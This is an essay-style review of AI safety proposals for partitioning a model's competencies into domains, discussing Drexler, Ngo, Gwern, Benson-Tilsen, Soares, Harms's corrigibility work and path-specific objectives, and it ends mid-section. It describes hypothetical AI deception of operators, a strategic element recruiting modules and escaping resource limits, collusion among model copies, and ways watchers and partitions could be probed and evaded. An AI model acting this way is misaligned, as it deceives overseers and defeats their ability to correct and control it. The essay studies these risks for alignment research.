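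For the gripper, the overseer has to know that a softer pad permits a different finger shape, that the cluster is busy until Thursday and that the technicians will reject anything they can't clean. One component therefore again combines knowledge of mechanics, computers and people. Even without the specialists' own knowledge, the overseer can use their competencies by sending them requests. The objection therefore does not depend on the separate claim that strategic thinking spreads through a single mind.

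Ngo also doubts that complex work can be divided neatly. While writing his comments, he had to constantly revise his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he does not see how separate services would do that together. He thinks powerful services will be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones will be hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that economic pressure will favor such agents anyway over "tool AI", which calculates the best action and shows it to a person instead of carrying it out. If human review takes a fraction h of the time per decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If h is one half, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first used the computer to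 check for blunders. Later they chose among its suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

Gwern adds that agents learn better because they can choose what to find out next. Suppose a system wants to know the grip force at which a wet vial stops slipping, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing evenly spaced forces takes about 1,000 trials, while testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time takes about 10. Choosing its own tests is a real advantage, but a system can do this while working only on mechanics, and Drexler's services include agents with bounded tasks. Gwern's argument about learning therefore counts against purely passive tools more than against specialized ones. His argument about speed is harder for Drexler to answer, since people who want speed have a reason to remove themselves from the process.

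The forum post *Tools want to become agents* points to another way a planner might gain power. Its controller may ask for the best plan that uses the available resources, and the AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most effective. The best plan for the gripper might therefore begin by giving the planner control of the cluster.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler answers that coordination is a service too, and that developers can divide it like any other. A chemical plant's manager, for example, needs only some of its chemists' knowledge. Drexler also describes a machine translation system in which one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks came to specialize in different aspects of language during training, without anyone assigning their specialties. This shows that a coordinator can be simple when its task is to route fragments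 of text, but not that a simple coordinator could plan a long project.

Drexler replies that the argument from speed applies to tactics more than to strategy. A missile defense system or a trading program can't wait for a person to decide. But strategies take shape over months or years, and a strategy people chose slowly can still provide for an immediate response. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so senior decision-makers would lose little by keeping the choice for themselves, and they have an obvious reason to want to.

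Drexler would also have several systems propose plans and others criticize them, so that no single planner has the final say. The systems might collude against their users, but he expects this to be difficult if there are many of them, they differ in knowledge and purpose, and they keep no memory between tasks. In a later essay, he uses the term "open agencies" for arrangements that delegate planning and implementation to AI systems under human guidance.

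The reply shows that broad planning does not logically require one component with a lasting goal of its own, but not that people will build planners without one. Drexler sees no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he accepts that services could combine into a dangerous agent without anyone intending it. According to Ngo, Drexler also agrees that it would be dangerous for companies to merge their services into a single system and tell it to maximize shareholder value. Ngo expects the remaining disagreement to be about how much performance people would give up by dividing the overseer into separate parts, which neither of them measured.

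### Teams of agents in 2026

Developers now routinely build systems in which one model directs many others, and both sides can find support in them. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler in *My agents are working. Are yours?* with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent. The essay Clark was discussing, Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, says that systems with multiple components have become dominant and that orchestration, the work of coordinating the components, is now central. Drexler is judging his own forecast there, but the trend he describes is real.

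The same systems also support much of what Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their models act more like agents because users want it. The teams also usually have a planner. Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes models that direct specialized agents, and suggests that being a generalist is becoming a specialized role. Drexler sees this as one more division of labor, but Ngo warned about a generalist that directs all the specialists.

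Most importantly, the members of such a team are often copies of one general-purpose model with different instructions, so each copy has a narrow job but keeps every competency. The copy that writes the gripper's report has the same knowledge of chemistry as the copy that chooses the polymer, and the same knowledge of psychology as the one that communicates with the operators. Copies are also poor checks on one another, since similarity is one of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier. Developers who wanted the specialists of his 2015 proposal would have to train them on different material, and they have little commercial reason to do so when they can use a team of copies.

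## The argument that a strategic goal will recruit every competency

Ngo's objection concerns a planner that developers deliberately put in charge of separate services. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI safety researcher who proved the "cheap lunches" theorem with Nate Soares, argues that one part of a single mind could take over the rest even if nobody built it to plan. In a short 2023 forum essay, he compares a mind that keeps gaining competencies to a prairie that builds up dry grass until a spark sets it on fire.

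He presents the argument informally and calls it very far from watertight. Laid out as premises, it runs like this:

1. A mind makes many difficult goals achievable, in many domains, without itself pushing strongly toward any of them.
2. One element of the mind begins to act strategically. It chooses actions from every available domain according to whether they will steer the long-term future toward a particular outcome.
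3. The other elements help to achieve goals for whatever uses them, so they will work for the strategic element too.
4. The other elements do not resist, because resisting would itself be a strong push toward a goal.
5. The strategic element can therefore recruit all the others, and the whole mind now serves its outcome.

An element can be any part of a mind, such as a concept, a skill or a subprogram. Suppose the gripper designer uses its knowledge of mechanics, chemistry, computers and people only when an operator's request calls for it. If some part of it then started choosing actions by how many grippers will exist in fifty years, the knowledge of computing clusters it had used for operators' requests would be equally useful for that aim.

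Benson-Tilsen argues that a strategic element, if one appears, will have a large stock of competencies ready to use, but does not argue that one will appear.

### Making a goal achievable and pursuing it

The argument starts from a mind that makes goals achievable without pursuing them. Benson-Tilsen (2022) had already tried to explain this idea in *possibilizing vs actualizing*. One of his examples is a speed cuber who studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts it down, and works out the moves before touching it again. This planning makes the solution possible, and the cuber then achieves it by turning the faces.

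Under one definition Benson-Tilsen considers, work in one domain is pure preparation if it makes goals in other domains easier to reach but has effects only in its own domain. A chemistry component that finds a polymer for the gripper would meet this definition if it did nothing but chemistry. He leaves open what notion of domain would make the definition work, so the definition faces the same difficulty as domaining.

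He also lists reasons to doubt that the distinction is real. A hammer lets someone build a house, but somebody has to forge the hammer, and gaining knowledge often takes experiments that change the world. Important work may also draw on so many domains at once that none is free of action. Whether an element merely prepares may also depend on the mind around it, which would be a bigger problem for designers because they could not certify a component as harmless by testing it alone.

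If the distinction fails, the argument loses its premise, but this isn't reassuring, because a mind with broad competencies would then already be pushing the world in some direction. Benson-Tilsen grants the distinction for the sake of argument and asks whether a mind of the safer kind would stay that way.

### Why a watcher would need to understand strategy

A developer might add a watcher, a part of the mind that detects and suppresses a strategic element. Benson-Tilsen answers that the watcher would have to notice and close off every indirect way the element could gain influence. In the gripper designer, it might have to recognize that a request for extra simulations and a change to the report form belong to the same plan. To do this reliably, a watcher would need to know a great deal about how one part of a mind can take over the others. Because that knowledge would also be in the mind,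 the strategic element might recruit it.

The difficulty is smaller for a watcher outside the mind, such as Yudkowsky's separate checkers, whose knowledge would be harder to recruit. A watcher might also look for growth instead of trying to understand plans, much as a fuse cuts off a current regardless of why it rose. For example, a simple counter could stop the system when its chemistry component started to receive requests from four domains instead of one. But an element that knows what the counter counts could easily get around it.

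Benson-Tilsen would like his conclusion to be false, and mentions one way it might be. Selection for creativity might produce minds that stay open to new ideas and therefore to new purposes. Such minds would tend to prevent any single purpose from taking over, because that would shut out the others.

### Objections from readers

One reader thought the argument commits a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. The mind as a whole may make goals achievable without pushing for any, but it doesn't follow that every part does the same. A committee, for instance, may push for nothing because its members push hard in different directions. A newcomer that tried to take over such a committee would meet plenty of resistance.

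Benson-Tilsen accepted the point but replied that the argument has an unstated premise, not a fallacy. The premise is that a mind has parts that something else could use, much as a car that moves under its own power presumably has removable parts that store and release energy. He conceded a mind could instead be an obscure mess, where a newcomer could get work done only by making requests from outside like everyone else. He doubts this because he thinks the parts of a mind strongly tend to become available to one another.

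Clean modules with readable messages, like those Kulveit proposed, are easier for people to inspect, but they may also be easier for a strategic element to use. A tangled network has fewer parts that are easy to recruit, but also fewer places for engineers to put a barrier.

Another reader objected that the essay gives no mechanism, and suggested one. In the reader's example, one part of a system can work out which actions lead to a desired result, a second can carry out actions, and a third starts to act strategically. The third part only has to connect the other two to its own goal. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this is basically what he meant, but with many more parts. The strategic element learns to use one piece of understanding in planning, then does the same with another.

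The process sustains itself because each competency gained makes the next easier to gain. Benson-Tilsen compares it to a degenerate form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI uses its abilities to increase those same abilities. The strategic element needs no new ideas because it only finds uses for understanding that the mind already has.

A small model, with invented numbers, shows what this acceleration would mean. Suppose that a mind has N competencies, that the strategic element starts with one of them, and that an element with k competencies needs time τ/k to recruit another. Recruiting all the rest then takes

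T = τ(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)).

With ten competencies and τ = 10 days, T is about 28 days, compared with 90 if every recruitment took 10 days. The first recruitment takes 10 of those days and the last just over one. If real systems behaved at all like this, the best time to stop the process would be near the start.

Benson-Tilsen also tells a story about a program made of linked modules for tasks such as programming, experimenting and modeling the outside world. A newcomer that knows almost nothing about its surroundings gets help from one module, uses it to learn about others, and combines their abilities. It gets stuck several times, and each time a module it has already reached supplies a missing piece. It eventually removes the limits on its own resources and goes on to recruit more modules. The program's division into modules gives little protection because requests can travel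 indirectly from one module to another.

He doesn't mean the story to be realistic, and he admits that it leaves the newcomer's properties unclear. This gap is serious because the newcomer tries to gain control from the outset and recognizes opportunities to do so, and the story doesn't explain how it came to do either. The story illustrates how recruitment might spread once it has begun, but gives no reason to expect it to begin.

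One reader suggested three precedents: office politics spreading through a university, an aimless student taking up an ambitious ideology, and a virus moving through a computer network. The reader thought none matched perfectly. Benson-Tilsen replied that a true wildfire could learn to act through any channel and would seek control without limit, whereas students who join an effective altruism club (part of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) mostly keep to a narrow set of channels. The reader answered that these students do apply their new aim to more of their lives than before, which makes them a useful partial example. Benson-Tilsen added that empires and social movements tend to undermine themselves by harming their subjects or making their members unable to think independently.

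His replies keep the argument from depending on weak precedents, but they also leave it with no observed case to support it. The human examples suggest that an ambitious goal can recruit some of the competencies around it and then stop before recruiting the rest.

### A search that accepts any goal

A related argument gives a reason to expect ready-made competencies in trained systems. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. People can do this. Within a couple of years, one of his acquaintances found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, built a prototype of an office and set the moderation rules for a website.

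Such a search is retargetable, meaning the same procedure works for different goals. It can also call itself, as when a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle first looks for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. The gripper designer could use one search procedure for both "find a softer pad" and "get more computing time", although these goals belong to different domains.

Searching every possible plan would take far too long, so the procedure needs shortcuts. One general way to find them is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests where to look first. Wentworth says that shortcuts usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. Checking the calendar first helps someone with little free time,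 whether they are planning a meeting or a vacation. If he is right, an AI that acquired a new goal could pursue it using the shortcuts it already had, as well as the search procedure.

Wentworth expects training to produce this kind of search because training tends to favor compact solutions. A solution that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. A system that faces varied problems can be more compact if it reuses one search procedure instead of storing a method for each problem.

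Ivan Vendrov, who argued the opposite in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the step about compactness. Evolution has to fit the instructions for a brain into a small genome, but neural networks face no such tight limit on their parameters. He believes that ordinary training favors small parameter values, which don't necessarily make for a short description. He also noted that in 2022 engineers could shrink language models only about twofold before performance fell dramatically, so most of the parameters seemed to be in use. Still, Wentworth's points about shortcuts and self-calling procedures moved him substantially toward expecting search inside networks.

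Current language models take almost any task described in words and return a plan, so their behavior roughly fits Wentworth's definition. This behavior doesn't show whether they contain a distinct search procedure that engineers could confine. *Searching for Searching for Search* concludes that looking for one inside a network raises such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing.

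Benson-Tilsen's argument also needs a search that can use any knowledge, which Wentworth's definition does not require. A route finder accepts any start and destination on its map but uses no information except the map. Likewise, a search could accept any goal in mechanics but have access only to knowledge of mechanics. However, the pressure toward compactness that Wentworth describes would presumably favor one search connected to all of a network's knowledge over a separate search for each domain.

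### Harmless skills that combine into deception

Benson-Tilsen's premises require an element with a long-term goal. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares (2023) describes how separate skills could combine harmfully without any element having such a goal. He considers an AI that has learned in training to shut down any thought that leads toward deceiving its operators, and argues that this doesn't remove the cause of deception. If deceiving the operators would help with the AI's task, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at exploiting useful facts may exploit this one without recognizing it as deception.

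In his story, the AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Long instructions cause delays because the operators stop to read them. The AI cannot think about the operators' review, so it treats the delays as an unexplained fault. It also has no memory of the cases in which operators rejected its instructions, because its designers wanted to keep it from learning to avoid interruption. From the remaining cases, it infers a more than 1% chance that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years.

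The AI then restates the problem in an abstract form and solves that, as it has done successfully with other problems it couldn't solve directly. The abstract form is a network of points and weighted connections, which the AI also uses for strategy games and for routing data. The solution is to schedule the sending of the instructions so that careful review is less likely. The AI's safeguards never operated on problems in this form, and making them do so might have damaged its ability to play games or route data.

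Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to work differently. He claims more generally that any set of skills flexible enough for difficult engineering will combine in ways that nobody planned. Training an AI to avoid obvious deception would barely reduce its abilities, but training it not to combine its skills in new ways would cripple it. *thoughts on solving deep deception* also notes that a system can mislead someone without considering how to deceive them.

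Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, raised several objections to a draft. He thought that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its reasoning faithfully, not just to penalize deceptive behavior. He also asked why an AI that could not take the direct route would turn to an abstract network problem instead of something much more mundane. Soares answered that he had met researchers who did propose simply penalizing deception, but agreed that Xu's question was fair. It makes the particular story less plausible, although a more mundane way around the training would support Soares's conclusion just as well.

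The story is a particular problem for limits on search. A designer might allow an AI to solve abstract network problems because they seem to contain no psychology. But the AI can translate facts about people into numbers, and its search can then use those facts without crossing any visible boundary. A limit on knowledge would work better if it kept those facts from the AI. Even that would be difficult in the story, where the AI learned about its operators from the timing of ordinary laboratory work.

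Soares sees at least two possible solutions. One is to ensure that deceiving the operators really would not help the AI with any of its goals. The other is to ensure that the AI never combines its skills in ways that lead to deception. He thinks the second would require a deep understanding of the AI's thinking, and probably a whitelist of domains. The AI would alert its operators whenever a new combination of skills sharply raised its predicted chance of success, and many people would review these combinations. So he treats something like domaining as one part of a demanding system of oversight.

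### What a partition would have to withstand

Dividing an AI's competencies mainly undermines the premise that they will serve whatever uses them. The chemistry component would answer only approved questions for the gripper task. The division would also directly restrict a strategic element, since an element confined to one domain cannot choose means from every domain. It would not stop such an element from arising.

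A partition also avoids part of the problem with watchers, because it has no goals and its designers don't have to share what they know about takeovers. But unlike a good watcher, it doesn't respond to new methods, so any gap its designers leave stays open until somebody finds it.

How secure the boundary between domains must be depends on whether anything is searching for a gap in it. Mateusz distinguishes between putting a boundary around a domain and having no interface through which effects could spread. If nothing is searching, a lack of ready connections may be enough to keep competencies apart. It might prevent many accidental combinations, for example by keeping data about operators' habits away from the component that schedules experiments. It would do much less against a strategic element, because such an element grows by making connections.

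Suppose a partition has 200 interfaces, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a usable flaw. A system that uses one interface at random has a 1% chance of encountering a flaw, but a system that tests all 200 will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A partition that looks reliable in ordinary use could therefore fail when a system searches it for flaws.

Still, the partition only has to withstand what an element can do with the competencies on its own side. An element that arose in mechanics would have knowledge of friction and glass, which is little use against a software barrier, but one that arose among the skills for managing computers might already be able to get through. Mateusz similarly argues that restrictions added after training hold only if the system lacks the skills to get around them. The most important competencies to separate are therefore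 those that could defeat the separation, such as computer security and predicting people. If recruitment accelerates as Benson-Tilsen expects, a barrier around these competencies would also act when the strategic element was weakest.

A partition protects least when a strategic goal arises in a planner that is allowed to use every domain, because that planner has no barrier to cross.

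## Limiting an AI's aims or effects instead of its thoughts

If the danger lies in a planner that can use every domain, designers could leave its knowledge intact and change its aims or what it can gain by its actions. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favors changing the aims. In 2024 he argued that dividing a system's reasoning makes it less capable and can also make it less safe.

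### Dangers that no single part can see

Harms grants that division lets designers limit each part differently and keeps bad reasoning in one part from immediately spreading to the rest. But a system can notice some dangers only if it can combine facts from several parts.

Suppose the mechanics component of the gripper designer calculates that fast handling will warm the pads to 60 °C, and the chemistry component has data showing that the polymer it chose softens at 50 °C. The gripper will drop vials even though each component did its own work correctly. The operators could prevent this by having the mechanics component pass the temperature to the chemistry component, but only if somebody realized beforehand that temperature mattered.

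In Harms's own example, one system designs cars and thinks about nothing else, while another tells people whether a design will have long-range effects. Each car contains an AGI that can itself design cars, and these AGIs will conspire with one another once the cars are on the road. The designer never considers whether its product could cause an irreversible disaster. The evaluator does, but it has no access to the designer's thoughts and fails to notice the AGI. So neither system warns anyone, even though both are corrigible. A merged system would know about the AGI and could work out the consequences.

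Harms admits that the example is cartoonish. It depends on the evaluator seeing very little, and developers could show it more without merging the two systems. Yudkowsky already lets checkers reason more widely than the component that builds solutions. An evaluator that also received the full design and a record of the designer's reasoning might well flag a car for having so much software. The more the evaluator has to understand, the closer its knowledge comes to that of a merged system, although it still only answers yes or no and doesn't design anything.

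The merged system helps only if it reports what it finds. If its goal is faulty, it can use the same knowledge that would let it recognize a danger to decide which dangers to leave out of the report. Harms's example therefore assumes that the merged system is corrigible, as its two halves were. Supporters of division have to assume that they can predict what a checker will need to see, and that a planner with broad knowledge is more dangerous than whatever the checkers miss.

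### Whether a corrigible AI must understand its operators

Harms objects even more strongly to behaviorism, Yudkowsky's principle that a limited AI should not model other minds in detail. A corrigible AI has to distinguish its principal, the person or group it answers to, from everything else around it. It also has to tell the instruction "when I say 'shut down', turn off" apart from an actual order to shut down. Harms thinks an AI that can't represent a person's wish to fix it could not be corrigible. He agrees that an AI should avoid modeling hostile minds in detail, but considers a ban on modeling any mind an extreme overreaction.

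He also imagines a spaceship captain who tells the ship's AI to deactivate while it has the life-support system disassembled. An AI trained only to stop on command might shut down without mentioning the problem, whereas one that understood why people want to be able to stop it would tell the captain and offer to reassemble the system first.

But domaining does not require keeping information about people out of the whole system. Drexler's chat-and-sketch bot has a detailed model of its users, while the design generators behind it never receive their words. A component like that could interpret orders and corrections while the search for a finger shape ran without any model of the operators. A switch that cuts the power also works whether or not the AI understands it, and Harms wants such switches too. His argument is therefore stronger against behaviorism applied to a whole system than against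 keeping knowledge of people out of most searches.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, a strategy known as CAST. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies this strategy to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie most current AI systems. The model's overriding objective would be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it.

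In one of Harms's stories, a corrigible AI that has been drawing cats on request realizes it could draw more by building a factory. It drops the idea because a factory is large, hard to undo and outside the request. The person can still ask for a factory later. Similarly, a corrigible gripper designer could know how to get into a colleague's account and still not do it, because nobody asked it to and the operators might not be able to reverse the consequences. It would ask for more computing time instead.

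Harms wants the AI to have no goal besides corrigibility, not even an ethical one, because any other goal gives it a reason to resist changes that would weaken that goal. An AI that also cared about making good grippers might resist a correction that would lead to worse ones. He also hopes that a mostly corrigible AI would let people find and repair its remaining faults. An AI with slightly wrong human values would probably defend them instead. He considers corrigibility much simpler than human values, and therefore easier to achieve with imperfect training.

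The difficulty is that the single goal has to be close to right. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which sets out MIRI's reasons for pessimism, an AI merely trained to be corrigible is liable to learn brittle substitutes that look good in training but point in subtly wrong directions. The last principle on Yudkowsky's list is a general understanding of corrigibility, from which an AI could work out the others. He advises against trying to build this into a system in a hurry, because it is much harder to define precisely than the other principles.

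Harms's attempt to write the goal as a formula shows how badly a plausible version can fail. He wanted the AI to maximize its principal's power, meaning how far outcomes follow what the principal asks for. In a simplified case, the formula is

power = average over v and v′ of [ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random, and f(a, b) is the outcome the AI produces for a person who really holds values a and makes a request that expresses values b. In both terms, v is the standard for judging the outcome, but the request expresses v in the first term and v′ in the second. The difference is supposed to measure how much the request matters.

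Suppose people are equally likely to want soft pads or hard pads. The pads they want are worth 1, the other pads 0, and a wrecked laboratory −100. An AI that always supplies what people request scores 0 when v and v′ match and 1 when they differ, for an average of 0.5. A second AI supplies the requested pads only when the request differs from what the person wants, and wrecks the laboratory when the two agree. When v and v′ match, both terms are −100 and cancel. When they differ, the score is 1 − (−100) = 101, so the average is 50.5. Since people usually request what they want, the second AI would usually wreck the laboratory, despite its far higher score.

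Harms reported this flaw himself in 2025 and withdrew the formula except as a cautionary tale. CAST does not depend on the formula. None of the researchers who read his work seem to have noticed the flaw before he did. He has also become less confident about near misses, because two minds may behave almost equally corrigibly and still be built so differently that no series of small adjustments leads from one to the other. He credits this point to Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, who in *AI Corrigibility Debate* doubts that attempting CAST would make a superintelligent AI behave better on a sufficiently early try. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms said he was looking for collaborators because researchers had done almost no experimental work on CAST.

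Success would bring a different risk, because a purely corrigible AI leaves ethics to its principal. Harms expects it would help a principal build a biological weapon, after checking several times that the principal understood the consequences. One reviewer of *CAST*, Harms's series of essays, worries that this would concentrate too much power. The reviewer also suggests that Drexler's bounded tasks seem to produce corrigibility without anyone having to train it as a goal, though people will still be tempted to give AI systems less bounded tasks.

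CAST thus depends on training getting close enough to its target that later corrections can fix the remaining errors. If training misses by more than that, the AI still has all its competencies. Partitioning an AI's competencies can work even with a worse goal, but only while the system, which may be pursuing that goal, can't get past the boundaries.

### A tool that leaves the rest of the plan alone

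John Wentworth and David Lorell connect corrigibility to an AI's effects. In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), they propose that people think of something as corrigible exactly to the extent that they can usefully think of it as a tool. *What is a Tool?* explains tools by looking at how people plan. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas might choose the main roads and leave gaps in the plan, such as which exits to take in Bakersfield and where to buy gas. These choices can wait because they hardly affect one another, except through a few quantities such as travel time.

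Many plans have similar gaps, and a tool makes a group of them easy to fill. A screwdriver, for example, helps when a plan requires turning a screw. To be useful in many different plans, it has to turn the screw without disturbing the rest of the plan. A screwdriver that turns screws well but sprays flames out the back is a bad tool in a wooden house.

People also need to see what a tool is doing and correct it along the way. A drill that gives no sign when the torque suddenly rises will strip screws and crack wood. Wentworth and Lorell treat this need as an unstated requirement of nearly every problem, not as part of what makes something a tool.

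The operators' plan for their laboratory is missing a gripper design. The plan also includes a budget, other people's computing jobs and a decision about whether to build the gripper. A tool-like AI would supply the design and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. If it took over a colleague's account, it would be a bad tool even if the gripper were excellent.

This account doesn't directly limit the AI's thinking. Wentworth and Lorell think an AI can solve a subproblem extremely well and still be tool-like, so long as the extra effort causes no side effects and doesn't make the work harder to see or correct. They also don't find that being a good tool requires limited reasoning. The designer could consider chemistry, computers and psychology together if its effects stayed within the gap.

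Kulveit's proposal of separate modules with readable messages would make both the AI and its output easier to inspect and correct. Wentworth and Lorell are less sure about the inside of a tool. They agree that a good tool doesn't necessarily have internals that are easy to inspect and correct, but Lorell leans slightly toward including this property in the definition of corrigibility, and Wentworth leans slightly against. A screwdriver needs no internal modules because anyone can watch what it does. Lorell's position looks stronger for an AI whose designs are too complicated for people to judge from the outside.

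A tool's users must still decide what they want and break it into problems the tool can solve, so they can't hand over a task like "figure out what we should want". The account also lacks a precise definition of a side effect. What counts as one depends on where people divide a plan into subproblems, and Wentworth and Lorell say nobody has yet characterized how people do that.

Wentworth and Lorell themselves pointed out another limit in a later essay that developed the idea. So far they had shown only that a subgoal is corrigible toward other subgoals of the same final goal. A chef who wants a restaurant to succeed will keep out of the other chefs' way, but might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. Likewise, a gripper designer could respect every part of the operators' plan and still harm somebody who has no place in it. Harms, who posts as Raelifin, replied that the chefs'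 cooperation hardly depends on their having subgoals. They all want the restaurant to succeed, and he expects any two agents that know they share an aim to coordinate and make their actions clear to each other.

One reader of the 2024 essay used a more explicit working definition of a corrigible AI, as one that obeys commands and affects the world only through causal pathways its operators have whitelisted. Before acting, the AI would list the pathways its plan uses, and the operators could veto any of them. But the same rule would have to cover how the AI presents this list, and the reader saw no way to stop the resulting regress except to build a few approved pathways into the original design.

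### Removing the reason to influence someone

A mathematical method for controlling causal pathways already exists, though it specifies the pathways an AI should not exploit instead of the ones it may. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply it to what they call delicate parts of the world. These parts, such as a person's political beliefs, are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. They aim to train an AI that has no reason to change these parts.

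The method begins with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the AI's decision, its reward and the other relevant variables, and whose arrows show which variables affect which. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, showed that designers can use such a graph to identify which variables an agent may have an incentive to control. A variable is a candidate if it lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the reward.

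For the gripper, the decision is a submission, consisting of a design and a report. The reward is 1 if the operators approve the design and the gripper works, and 0 otherwise. The graph has these arrows:

- submission → gripper quality → reward
- submission → operators' opinion → reward
- gripper quality → operators' opinion

Because a path runs through the operators' opinion, the AI can gain by influencing it. To protect that opinion, designers cut both arrows that lead into it when they calculate the AI's score. They replace the actual opinion with the one that would have followed a default submission, such as a plain form with the required measurements. If a is the AI's submission, ā the default, Q the gripper's quality, O the operators' opinion and U the reward, then training changes from

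maximize E[U(Qₐ, Oₐ)] to maximize E[U(Qₐ, Oā)]

where E means the expected value. The submission still determines the quality, but it can no longer raise the score by changing the opinion.

In the earlier illustration of Drexler's approach, the flattering report beat the honest one because its higher chance of approval outweighed its weaker design. If the default form has a 0.70 chance of approval, the path-specific score uses 0.70 for both reports. The honest report then scores 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and the flattering one scores 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56.

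The AI can keep all its knowledge of psychology, because the method removes the benefit of using it on the operators. The method also removes some harmless incentives. The AI now gains nothing from making a drawing clear if the clarity affects only the operators' opinion, so the operators have to require clear drawings separately.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method on a task in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and collects 10. When the experimenters calculated the reward as if the person stayed on the path, the optimal agent took the long path. If the person ended up in the river by accident, the agent took the short path, because the method does not stop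 it from responding to a change it had no incentive to cause.

The second test used simulated users who grow more interested in whatever topics a recommendation system shows them. The users' preferences drifted less when they were protected, while the recommendations remained about as accurate and training took less than 15% longer. They still drifted, though. Even random recommendations changed what users liked, and accurate ones changed it faster because they showed users the same topics more often.

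The method is therefore safe only when the protected variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. The operators' opinion might not be that stable, since a report format chosen only to save space could still mislead a tired reader.

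Designers also need, in advance, the causal graph, a moral judgment about which variables to protect, a way to observe or estimate those variables, and a forecast of what would happen after the default action. Experiments alone usually can't supply the values the calculation needs. The gripper graph has this problem because quality affects the reward both directly and through the operators' opinion. A good enough simulation would avoid this problem, but it would need a model of how the operators form opinions, and designers would have to keep that model away from the AI if they also wanted to limit its knowledge.

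The guarantee also covers only an AI that optimizes the modified score. A strategic element with some other goal would have its own reasons to influence the operators. Even without such an element, an incentive can remain if the graph omits a variable. For example, if a supervisor allocates computing time but is not in the graph, the AI can still gain by winning the supervisor over. A set of protected variables is a list of prohibitions, so it has the weakness that led Yudkowsky to prefer whitelists.

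Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's variables are hard to define in real settings, where it is often unclear how to divide up reality. For example, anyone who wants to protect "the operators' opinion" must decide whether that includes their mood, their trust in the AI and what they hear from coworkers.

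## Whether there is a fact about where one domain ends

Designers who divide an AI's competencies into domains have to decide what each domain includes. If knowledge comes in natural units, they can look for the existing boundaries. Otherwise they have to draw the boundaries themselves, and the AI may find many useful connections across them.

### Separate domains and shared background

Under Arbital's definition, X and Y are separate domains if a system could learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing about the other. This is a weak condition. People can learn arithmetic without learning how stresses spread through glass, so the two are separate domains, although nobody can calculate stresses without arithmetic. The gripper designer's operators want it to be good at mechanics and poor at predicting people. Mechanics and psychology may meet the definition only because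 a good psychologist may know no mechanics, which doesn't help the operators.

A stricter definition allows for knowledge that every domain uses. It starts with a set of domains Z and a background W of methods and knowledge that the system can use in any of them. A domain X is distinct within Z, relative to W, if the system can reason well about X using ideas that relate mostly to one another and not to the other domains in Z. For the gripper, Z might contain mechanics, materials chemistry, computer systems and psychology, while W contains arithmetic, English and a general grasp of cause and effect. Mechanics and chemistry can then be distinct even though both use arithmetic, because arithmetic is part of W.

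The answer now depends on what designers put into W. Putting more into W leaves less to connect the domains, so they look more distinct. If W included a general understanding of how people pursue goals, psychology might contain only facts about particular operators. Psychology would then be distinct from mechanics, but keeping it from the AI would achieve little.

### Blue cars and red cars

Some pairs of domains are close on any reasonable choice of background. Arbital's example is blue cars and red cars. Almost every method for driving or predicting blue cars also works for red ones, and a system that has mastered one needs little or no further learning to master the other.

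Engineers could still build a system that drives only blue cars by adding something that stops it from driving red ones. This inhibition increases the distance between the two abilities, but only by the work it takes to find and remove it. Suppose a blue-car driver needs one more hour of practice to drive red cars, and removing the inhibition takes ten hours. The distance rises from 1 hour to 11, while a system that had never learned to drive might need hundreds. Apart from the inhibition, the two domains are as close as before, because the system still has the driving skill and uses it on blue cars.

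The difference matters most when an inhibition fails. *general intelligence*, a companion to Arbital's entry, discusses a proposal for an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things. If the features that block the bad things stop working, the AI can immediately do them. The same would be true of a gripper designer that can predict its operators but is blocked from using that skill. A designer that had never learned to predict people would first have to learn, which would take time and data and give somebody a chance to notice.

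### What different domains have in common

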